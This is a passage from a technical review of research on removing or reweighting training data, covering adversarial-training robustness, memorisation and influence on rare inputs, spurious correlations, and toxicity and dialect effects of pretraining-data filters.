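Removing the hardest training images let the network correctly classify 156 more of the 10,000 test images under attack, but it misclassified 249 more when the images were unaltered. Removing the easiest images lowered accuracy under attack, so the gain did not come simply from having a smaller training set.

Robust accuracy improved as the researchers removed up to about 20% of the training set, then declined as they removed more. In those runs, they removed images only after the network had trained on the full set for 90 of the 110 passes. When they instead removed the 5,000 hardest images from the start, robust accuracy at the end of training was 48.81%, compared with 46.07% for a network trained on every image, and clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower.

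Another version of this experiment kept the 5,000 hardest images but gave them random labels. Robust accuracy hardly changed, at 45.67%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.82% to 82.31%. The hard images' correct labels therefore improved clean accuracy but contributed almost nothing to robustness.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, include the random-removal control that the older experiments on standard training lacked. They scored each image by how often the network classified its attacked version correctly during training. They then removed either the lowest-scoring images or the same number of random ones, and retrained from scratch with early stopping. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is less likely to overestimate it than PGD alone.

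Dong and colleagues found that removing random images quickly reduced robust accuracy, but removing the lowest-scoring images reduced it by less than 1 percentage point, even when they deleted 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, removing only the very lowest-scoring images slightly improved robust accuracy. This is good evidence that these images contribute little to robustness under current training methods, but weaker evidence that deleting them improves robustness much. Many of the images looked ambiguous, and after inspecting them, the researchers concluded that label errors alone could not explain the effect.

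Removing the same images also reduces clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against adopting removal as a method, and present it only as a way to study adversarial training. Standard training on the harder-to-learn half of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean accuracy than standard training on the easier half.

Lee and colleagues found that pruning raised the clean accuracy of standard networks, which seems to conflict with this result. The difference may arise because their pruned training set had only 10,000 images, half of them chosen for being hard, and Sorscher and colleagues found that easy examples tend to be more useful when data are scarce. Removing hard images from the full CIFAR-10 training set lowered the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks, so an improvement in standard training can't be used to predict the effect in adversarial training.

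Lee and colleagues also report three results that affect how much weight to give the gain in robustness.

- The gain depended on the attack size. Removing the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy by about 0.7 points for attacks of 4/255 but lowered it by 0.3 points for attacks of 2/255.
- The gain appeared under the stronger attack but not under PGD. With the same 10% removed and an attack size of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 52.56% under Adaptive Auto Attack and fell from 56.44% to 56.18% under PGD. A gain that came from misleading a weak attack would show the opposite pattern.
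- The gain nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the same number of images from every class. This test used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that separately penalises errors on clean images and changes in the network's output under attack. Robust accuracy was 54.08% with no removal, 54.64% when they removed the hardest 10% overall, and 54.22% when they removed the hardest 10% of each class.

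The third result suggests that some of the benefit comes from training less on the harder classes. Differences of half a percentage point could also be due to chance.

### Label noise created by attacks

A clean training set can also acquire label noise during adversarial training. When an attack makes a picture of a cat look somewhat like a dog, the picture usually keeps the label "cat" with full certainty. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that this is a form of label noise. If, after an attack, the right label for each image in a group of very similar cat pictures is "cat" with 90% probability, labelling them all "cat" is equivalent to mislabelling about 10% of them.

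They derive a lower bound on this noise. For small attacks and large datasets, the main term is proportional to

ε · (1 − q),

where ε is the attack size and q is the average probability of the recorded label before the attack. Larger attacks and more ambiguous images therefore create more noise. This could explain why robust overfitting is worse in both cases, and why removing ambiguous images reduces it.

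To test the explanation, the researchers attacked a set of CIFAR-10 images once, then used standard training on the altered images, which stayed the same throughout. When the attacks were large enough, the network overfitted in the same way. It did not when they added random noise instead, even when the noise was much larger. Altering the images is therefore not enough to cause overfitting, and the direction of the change seems to matter.

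Their remedy is to change the labels instead of deleting the images. They first train one network adversarially, then train a second network on labels that blend the first network's predicted probabilities with the original labels. They choose the blend and the sharpness of the probabilities using separate validation images. On CIFAR-10, the new labels raised the best robust accuracy during training from 47.35% to 49.05%, and clean accuracy at the same point from 82.67% to 84.26%. By the end of training, robust accuracy had dropped to 41.42% with the original labels but only to 48.80% with the new ones.

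### Reducing the influence of hard examples

Lee and colleagues developed another way to soften labels, which they call difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS). Ordinary label smoothing gives the recorded class a target probability λ below 1 and divides the rest among the other classes. DPLS makes the target depend on the difficulty of the example:

λᵢ = 1 − (1 − λ) · sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the difficulty of example i on unaltered images, rescaled so that the easiest example scores 0 and the hardest scores 1. With λ = 0.5, the easiest example keeps a target of 1, one halfway up the scale gets 0.75, and the hardest gets 0.5. In a ten-class problem, each wrong class for the middle example gets about 0.028.

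The table compares robust accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack for networks trained with PGD. Uniform smoothing applies the same λ to every example.

| Dataset | No change | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

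DPLS did better than removal on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10 it also preserved clean accuracy, at 87.13% compared with 87.19% for the unchanged network and 86.44% after removal. Reducing the weight of hard examples without softening their labels gave 53.2% robust accuracy and 86.1% clean accuracy, so softening the labels seems to help in some way beyond making hard examples count for less.

On SVHN, robust accuracy with DPLS was 76.53% under PGD but only 42.01% under the stronger attack. The researchers acknowledge that the PGD figure shows signs of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients point the attack in unhelpful directions and make the network look more robust than it is. The gain of 6.8 points under the stronger attack is more credible.

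On CIFAR-10, DPLS raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points in the five harder classes and by 1.0 point in the five easier ones, so its gains did not come from neglecting the hard classes. DPLS helped less when combined with other improvements. For a method that already trained on a million extra generated images, it raised robust accuracy from 57.26% to 57.81%.

Xu and colleagues instead tried to reduce the influence only of atypical examples that resemble another class, such as the apple-like plate. In their method, benign adversarial training (BAT), the weight of a training image is

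w = exp(−α · q)

if its memorisation score exceeds a threshold and the network misclassifies its attacked version. Otherwise the weight is 1. Here q is the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong class for the attacked image, and α controls how sharply the weight falls.

Suppose the network classifies an attacked image of a plate as an apple with 90% probability. The image's weight is then 0.41 with α = 1 and 0.17 with α = 2. An atypical image of a plate that the network classifies correctly under attack keeps its full weight, whatever its memorisation score. BAT also adds a penalty that pushes apart the network's representations of typical images from different classes. The penalty's strength was 0.2 in the experiments.

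The table gives results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. It reports overall robust accuracy under AutoAttack but uses PGD for typical and atypical images, so the overall figures are not directly comparable with the others.

| Method | Overall clean | Overall robust | Typical clean | Typical robust | Atypical clean | Atypical robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, best robust accuracy | 56.9% | 23.6% | 90.6% | 59.0% | 29.5% | 7.7% |
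| Adversarial training, best clean accuracy | 57.8% | 20.2% | 88.3% | 51.0% | 40.1% | 8.3% |
| BAT, α = 1 | 59.5% | 24.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 36.3% | 8.7% |
| BAT, α = 2 | 59.3% | 24.0% | 92.3% | 60.3% | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Compared with the most robust ordinary network, BAT with α = 1 improved clean accuracy by 2.6 points and robust accuracy by 0.7 points. On a larger network, both gains were 2.3 points. But BAT requires memorisation scores, which take thousands of training runs to estimate, so a developer with a new dataset would probably need a substitute that takes less computation.

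Most of the improvement in clean accuracy came from atypical images, which the early-stopped network had largely failed to learn. But robust accuracy on those images was still below 9%, so even a method designed to keep useful atypical examples did almost nothing to protect rare inputs from attack.

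## What removal does to accuracy on rare groups

A model can lose much of its accuracy on a rare group with little change in its clean accuracy, as happened with the barred 7s. To detect the loss, researchers have to find out which test images depend on the deleted examples, or measure accuracy separately for each class or group. Experiments of both kinds show that removal can greatly reduce accuracy on rare inputs. However, some researchers have considerably raised a poorly served group's accuracy by choosing deletions for their likely effect on that group.

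### Measuring the influence of a training example

To test the long-tail theory, Feldman and Zhang needed to know which test images each training example helps with. They defined the influence of training example i on test image j as

infl(i, j) = Pr[j classified correctly, trained with i] − Pr[j classified correctly, trained without i].

Suppose networks trained with a particular barred 7 classify a barred 7 in the test set correctly 90% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 60% of the time. The training example's influence on that test image is the difference, 0.3. Its memorisation score is calculated the same way, but with accuracy measured on the training example itself instead of the test image.

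The researchers estimated these influences by reusing the networks they had trained on random 70% subsets to estimate memorisation scores. About 2,800 of the 4,000 CIFAR-100 networks had trained on any given image and about 1,200 had not, so the researchers could compare the two sets on every test image. By their error bound, the typical error is at most about 0.035 for a CIFAR-100 score and 0.05 for an ImageNet score. The scores probably overstate an example's importance slightly, since a network trained on only 70% of the data has fewer similar examples to learn from.

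### Removing memorised images

Feldman and Zhang deleted every training image above a chosen memorisation score, retrained, and compared the result with deleting the same number of random images. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of images that scored at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6 points.

The difference of 0.8 points amounts to about 400 of the 50,000 test images, after roughly 400,000 training images were deleted. The memorised images include outliers and mislabelled examples, which probably contribute little or nothing, so the average understates how much more useful the rest of them are than other training images.

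The researchers therefore looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images affected | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images affected by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

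The last row most closely matches the theory that a network benefits from memorising the only training example of a group. On ImageNet, 89% of the affected test images depended strongly on just one training image.

To check that these influences were real, Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs (at most 1,015, about 2% of the training set) and retrained 100 times. Clean accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images identified from the scores as affected, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall.

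This is strong evidence that removal can harm specific rare inputs, though some of the pairs provide little evidence about how a network handles new images. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were separate photographs that looked very similar.

### Why MNIST shows little of this

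Only 33 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits depended strongly on a memorised training digit. Feldman and Zhang point to the small variation among digits and the large number of examples per class as reasons. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class, compared with 500 in CIFAR-100, so an unusual digit is likely to have others like it in the training set.

If deleting the training digits in these pairs made a network misclassify all 33 test digits, its clean accuracy would fall by only 0.33 points. Studies that remove MNIST digits and check only clean accuracy could easily miss such damage.

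Removing examples with low influence scores can still do harm. If a training set contains five barred 7s, deleting any one may have no effect, because the other four are enough. All five would then have low influence scores, but deleting them together could leave the network unable to recognise a barred 7. A removal study on MNIST could check for this by reporting accuracy on groups such as barred 7s or 1s with serifs.

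### Memorised examples in text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran similar removal experiments on three text datasets. The tasks were to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative (SST-2), decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and sort questions and answers by topic (Yahoo! Answers). They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on a large amount of general text.

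They used a mathematical approximation to estimate how much a trained model's confidence in an example's label would fall if that example had slightly less weight in training. This took far less computation than training thousands of models would have, but it only approximated the effect of deleting the example.

The film review dataset also labels individual phrases as positive or negative, which allowed a direct check of whether high-scoring examples were atypical. In the highest-scoring tenth of negative sentences, 35.8% of the phrases were positive on average, compared with 23.2% for all negative sentences and 14.9% for the lowest-scoring tenth. One high-scoring sentence praised a film's premise at length before complaining about its clichés.

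Removing the 30% of SST-2 sentences with the highest memorisation scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 points for a random 30%. On 1,821 test sentences, that is about 26 extra errors compared with 13. The other two datasets showed the same pattern. The difference is small, as it was on ImageNet, and Zheng and Jiang did not look for pairs of training and test sentences. Their results support the claim that memorised examples are more useful than average, but do not show on which inputs accuracy falls when those examples are removed.

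### Pruning and the worst-served class

Studies of pruning give further evidence, although most pruning methods delete easy examples and keep many corner cases. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested five such methods and random deletion on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, and reported average accuracy and worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the network handles worst.

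Dynamic Uncertainty gave some of the best average results on CIFAR-100 but some of the worst for individual classes. The method keeps the images for which the network's confidence in the recorded label fluctuates most during training. That confidence can fluctuate as little for an image the network always gets wrong as for one it always gets right, so the method may delete both. It removed more images from the classes that were already difficult, and when 10% of CIFAR-100 remained, it had deleted some classes entirely.

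Vysogorets and colleagues proposed quotas based on each class's error rate. If r is a network's accuracy on a class after a preliminary round of training, and d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, the share of that class to keep is

d · (1 − r) / Z,

where Z is the average error rate over the dataset. Suppose a developer wants to keep half of a dataset with two equally large classes, on which the network is 90% and 60% accurate. Z is 0.25, so the developer keeps 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one. Within each class, the developer chooses at random which images to delete.

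The table shows results for CIFAR-100. GraNd keeps the images that would change the network most in a training step. Forgetting keeps those that the network most often learns and then gets wrong again.

| Training set | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 70.0% | 35.8% |
| Random half | 64.8% | 30.1% |
| Half chosen by GraNd | 58.5% | 31.7% |
| Half chosen by Forgetting | 65.2% | 34.0% |
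| Random half with class quotas | 63.7% | 45.3% |

The quotas raised worst-class accuracy by almost 10 points, while average accuracy fell by about 6. GraNd and Forgetting also tend to remove more images from easier classes, but using them to remove half of the data did not improve worst-class accuracy.

A simple model suggests why. Two classes of equal size form bell curves centred on −1 and 1, and the harder class is twice as spread out as the easier one. The boundary that minimises total errors misclassifies 4.8% of the easier class and 12.1% of the harder one. Randomly deleting half of the easier class moves the best boundary towards that class, and both error rates become 9.1%. Deleting the examples nearest the centre of each class also removes more from the easier class, but the boundary hardly moves because the examples where the classes overlap all remain.

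All CIFAR-100 classes have the same number of images, so the worst class is difficult but not rare. *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) included datasets with very unequal classes. In iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the largest class had 196,613 images and the smallest had 381.

Their method, RCAP, is milder than removal because it selects a new part of the training set before each pass through the data, so an image left out of one pass can return in the next. The number of images it takes from a class is proportional to the square root of the product of the class's size and its total loss. If one class has 10,000 images and a total loss of 100, and another has 100 images and a total loss of 25, RCAP takes 20 times as many images from the larger class, even though that class is 100 times as large. Within each class it favours images with a high loss, but it caps the loss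 so that probable label errors do not dominate the selection.

Hassan and colleagues compared RCAP with seven other methods on six datasets. The table gives each method's average and worst-class accuracy when using 10% of the images at a time. TDDS chooses a fixed subset based on how images affect training, and RS2 draws a new random sample for each pass.

| Method | CIFAR-100 average | CIFAR-100 worst class | iNaturalist average | iNaturalist worst class |
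|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 77.85% | 55.00% | 83.62% | 69.66% |
| TDDS | 40.98% | 5.33% | 63.19% | 0.00% |
| Class quotas of Vysogorets and colleagues | 29.99% | 11.00% | 78.32% | 65.14% |
| RS2 | 66.59% | 35.33% | 70.34% | 0.69% |
| RCAP | 70.92% | 48.33% | 82.97% | 68.49% |

On iNaturalist, the network trained with RS2 had an average accuracy of 70% but almost never recognised one of the classes. RS2 could eventually use every image, so it probably failed because the network had too little training on the smallest classes. RCAP and the class quotas, which select more images from the classes with more errors, largely avoided this failure.

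The paper calls these figures "worst-group accuracy", but its groups are whole classes. For CelebA, it reports 90.14% for a network trained on all the images, because it compares only blond with not blond. Studies that also split each class into men and women have found a worst-group accuracy below 50% on the same photographs. RCAP's results therefore do not show how well it preserves accuracy on a rare group within a class.

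### Misleading cues

Some images in a class can form a rare group because of their backgrounds. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, illustrate this with photographs of cows and camels. If most of the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network can learn to answer "cow" whenever the background is green. It will then mistake a camel on grass for a cow. The green background is a misleading cue, like the chest drain in the X-ray images. Researchers call the link between such a cue and the class a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what a cow is.

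The few training photographs of camels on grass, or of cows anywhere else, are corner cases with correct labels. They are also the only examples from which the network can learn that the background is an unreliable cue. If a developer deletes them, the background perfectly predicts the training labels.

Ordinary difficulty scores tend to pick out exactly these photographs, as Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show in a simplified mathematical model with two classes. Let α be the share of training examples in which the cue matches the class, and let s and c be the strengths of the cue and of the object itself. If

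s · (2α − 1) > c,

then early in training, examples with a matching cue have an expected loss below ln 2, the loss of a coin-flip guess, and the others have one above it. When the cue matches in 95% of cases, it only has to be about 11% stronger than the object for this to happen. A score that rises with the loss then marks a camel on grass as hard, however clearly the photograph shows the camel.

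The standard test for this problem is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Its 4,795 training images include only about 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water, together 5% of the set. If difficulty depended only on whether the background matched the type of bird, deleting the hardest 5% would remove every counterexample to the link between bird and background.

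Real scores are less consistent than that. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five scores and five rules for choosing which examples to keep, on ten datasets with known misleading cues. In one comparison across five datasets, two scores based on a network's predictions found the counterexamples substantially better than chance on every dataset. Scores based on how far an example's internal representation lies from others did little better than chance on the more realistic datasets.

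Dharmasiri and colleagues found that keeping the hard examples sometimes made a cue less common in the remaining data but did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. Models trained on different subsets could also have similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. Even with random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high as the subsets shrank, while worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

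### Removing the examples that teach the cue

Mulchandani and Kim found that a few training examples can cause most of a network's reliance on a cue. They drew a line across 100 training images of one CIFAR-10 class (2% of that class) and trained a network. They then drew the same line on every test image of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

When the 100 training images with the line were the easiest in their class, the network misclassified almost none of the test images with the line. When they were the hardest, it misclassified nearly all of them in the worst case. The number of marked images was the same, so the difference came from which images had the line. A network can learn to recognise a clearly visible cow from the cow itself, but when the cow is half hidden, the grass may be the easiest way to get the label right, so those images teach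 the network to rely on grass.

The researchers then removed such examples from CelebA. They trained a network to tell men from women, using data in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The network often mistook women with glasses for men. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing up to 97% of the easiest of these men did not help. Overall accuracy changed little.

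They also improved results for a poorly served group on CelebA by deleting a small share of the hardest images in each class, without knowing who wore glasses. The cue was weak enough in this dataset that images of men with glasses were spread evenly from easy to hard, so the deletion removed some of the most harmful ones.

The same approach does not work when the cue is strong, as in Waterbirds, because most of the hardest images are then the counterexamples. In that case, Mulchandani and Kim used background labels to delete hard images only from the groups where the background matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. They also made the two classes equal in size, so deleting hard images may not explain the whole gain.

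They reported a similar result for MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words are a misleading cue for contradiction. Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%, and average accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

### Choosing deletions by their effect

In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) estimate how each training example affects accuracy on the groups that the network handles badly, then delete the examples that lower it. Their method does not use difficulty.

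1. Estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the network's confidence in the right answer on each image in a separate validation set. The estimates come from the gradients of 100 networks, each trained on half of the data.
2. Average these effects within each group of validation images. Write τ(g, i) for the average effect of training example i on group g.
3. Combine the groups into one score, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss ℓ(g): A(i) = Σ exp(ℓ(g)) · τ(g, i) / Σ exp(ℓ(g)), where both sums run over the groups.
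4. Delete every training example with a negative score and retrain.

Suppose two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.2 and weights of 0.69 and 0.31. A training image that lowers confidence by 0.03 on the first group and raises it by 0.02 on the second scores about −0.015, so the method deletes it even though it helps the second group.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. The CelebA age task is to tell old people from young ones. Its training set has too many old men and young women, which makes sex a misleading cue for age. The last column is for a version that has no group labels. It infers likely groups by checking which training examples the predictions on the validation images depend on.

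| Dataset | Standard training | After deletion, with group labels for validation | After deletion, without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 45.9% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

On the age task, this method worked better than deleting examples until all the groups were the same size, and it deleted 2.4 times fewer examples. Its gains are not directly comparable with those of Mulchandani and Kim, whose standard network already had a worst-group accuracy of 74.8% on Waterbirds. The method can protect a rare group only if the validation set contains images of that group and either someone has labelled the group or the method infers it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that no method can protect every possible group without such information.

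Fazla and Hashemi also avoid group labels, by training one network to rely on the cue and a second to learn what the first one misses. This gives separate difficulty scores for the cue and the object. They used both scores to choose 10% of Waterbirds, which improved the worst-group accuracy of standard training by 11.33 points.

These gains depend on training a new network from the start. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers deleted the examples containing a rare cue but continued training the existing network on the rest. After 70 more passes through the data, the network relied on the cue about as much as before on all three datasets. Feldman and Zhang found something similar when they tried to save computation by retraining only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 network. Only 38 images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099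 under full retraining, because the earlier layers had already memorised the others.

### Unusual examples and misleading examples

The effect of removal on rare inputs in these experiments depended on the deleted images' influence, meaning what the network had learned from them. An image's rarity or difficulty is a poor guide to its influence. Feldman and Zhang deleted CIFAR-100 images that helped the network classify similar test images, and accuracy on those test images fell sharply. Jain and colleagues deleted images that made the network worse on its weakest groups, and accuracy on those groups rose.

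A half-hidden cow on grass and a clearly visible camel on grass could have the same difficulty score, but deleting the cow would make the network rely less on the background, and deleting the camel would make it rely on the background more. A developer who removes unusual or hard examples may delete both, and the result will depend on which kind is more common among the deleted examples. In Waterbirds, counterexamples like the camel are more common, so accuracy on the rare groups would probably fall. In the CelebA data with glasses, enough of the deleted images were misleading that accuracy on women with glasses rose.

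## Filtering unusual text out of language-model training data

Language models are first trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Most of this text comes from the web, and developers usually filter it beforehand, mainly to keep out offensive or badly written text, even if it is common or easy to learn. Filtering can also remove rare but harmless text, such as writing in a minority dialect.

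### How the filters work

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. The developers of C4, a large collection of English web pages, dropped every page that contained any word from such a list. The list originally kept offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Other filters use a classifier to score each document, and developers drop every document on the wrong side of a threshold. A common choice for toxicity is Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that people had rated for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity groups. It scores each document from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove a page that scores 0.6, while a threshold of 0.7 would keep it. Quality filters work similarly, but their classifier learns to recognise text that resembles a reference collection, such as Wikipedia and published books.

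Quality and toxicity scores can conflict. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) applied both scores to C4 and the Pile, a collection that includes books, scientific papers and computer code. Documents with high toxicity scores tended to have higher quality scores, perhaps because books are well edited but often contain strong language and sex. Scientific papers and code scored low on quality, so a strict quality filter could remove a lot of useful technical text.

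It is often unclear which filters a model's developers used. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and listed ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports did not mention a filter for harmful text. Other reports mention filtering only briefly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, says that the developers filtered "not safe for work" content out of the pretraining data.

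### What else the filters remove

Filtering by word list ignores context, so it can remove medical advice along with pornography. It can also remove conversations in which people use a slur about their own group in a friendly way. A quality classifier may give a low score to text in any dialect that rarely appears in its reference collection.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list, using a statistical model to estimate each document's dialect. The list removed 42% of the documents that the model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned English. African American English made up only 0.07% of the remaining documents. The researchers also grouped a random sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic. Only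 31% were in groups with largely sexual content, and the other groups included documents about medicine, science, law and politics.

The dialect figures are less certain than they look. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 documents that the same model had assigned to the dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents the model was least confident about, but in only 23% of those it was most confident about. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The 42% therefore probably includes many documents that share only some vocabulary with the dialect. Deas and colleagues also report that 13 of 16 newer filters were more likely to remove African American English than White Mainstream English, but they used the same model to choose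 the texts for that test.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines mentions of particular groups instead of dialects. Of the sentences that at least one of four filters flagged, the word list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender mentions. These percentages do not show what share of all such sentences a developer would lose. Two annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure could differ for ordinary web text.

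The effect also depends on the filter. In the earlier study by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the word list removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. A quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit removed more of the sentences that mentioned Western men (44.6%) than Western women (33.1%).

### Training with and without toxic text

To test how filtering affects a model, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on differently filtered versions of the same collection. They measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text. They also trained the models further on smaller datasets (fine-tuning) to recognise toxic text or answer questions.

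The table shows the changes relative to a model trained on all of C4. The last row is for a reverse filter, which removes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

| Toxicity filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
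| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |
| Reverse filter | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Filtering reduced toxic output much more than it reduced the other two scores. Recognition fell by more than the average on the hardest test, a set of examples designed to fool classifiers, where the strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6. All the models were fine-tuned on labelled toxic text before these tests, but this did not fully make up for what filtering had removed from the pretraining data.

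The researchers acknowledge that the drop in question answering may simply reflect the smaller amount of text. The smaller amount is less likely to explain the drop in recognition, because a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 improved recognition. The quality filter also increased toxic output.

Quality filtering improved most question-answering scores too, but this benefit may depend on training scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that unfiltered web text gave better results than filtered text when the model was large enough and trained for enough steps.

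### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, investigated whether a developer could include toxic text in pretraining and suppress toxic output afterwards. Their reasoning concerns how a network represents concepts. As it processes text, a network produces long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

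E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|,

where v(i) and v(j) are the directions of two concepts, each with a length of 1.

Suppose the direction for toxicity is (1, 0) and the direction for medicine is (0.8, 0.6). Their entanglement is 0.8, so moving the network's internal state one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from medicine. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare kind of sequence fell as the researchers added more examples of it. They expected the entanglement of toxicity in a language model to fall in the same way.

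They then trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text, to which they added text from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive posts, in proportions from 0% to 25%. To measure how clearly a model represented toxicity, they trained a linear classifier for each attention head, a small component of the network, to recognise toxic text from that head's activity. Adding 25% 4chan text raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, but it also increased the number of heads with high accuracy. These heads are the most useful for controlling the model.

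Li and colleagues steered the model by shifting the activity of 30 of these heads away from the toxic direction as it generated text. Steering too strongly raises the model's loss, meaning that it predicts ordinary text less well. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
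|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| C4 and 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| C4 and 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| C4 and 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| C4 and 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

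Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model on both sets of prompts, and its loss barely rose.

The advantage is less consistent when steering is stronger. Stronger steering raised the 4chan model's loss more than the C4 model's, so it is fairer to compare the two at a similar loss. For example, the 4chan model with medium steering was much less toxic on ToxiGen than the C4 model with strong steering, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

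Steering worked best when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data. With more, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the steered C4 model. Including 10% 4chan text lowered toxicity on ToxiGen from 38.86 to 27.45 when the models were then fine-tuned on pairs of better and worse answers, but only from 39.27 to 37.62 with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers.

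The models with 4chan text also trained on more text in total because the amount of C4 text was fixed, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of toxicity. Steering also leaves the model able to write toxic text, so it may suppress the tendency without removing it.

### Later results for and against filtering

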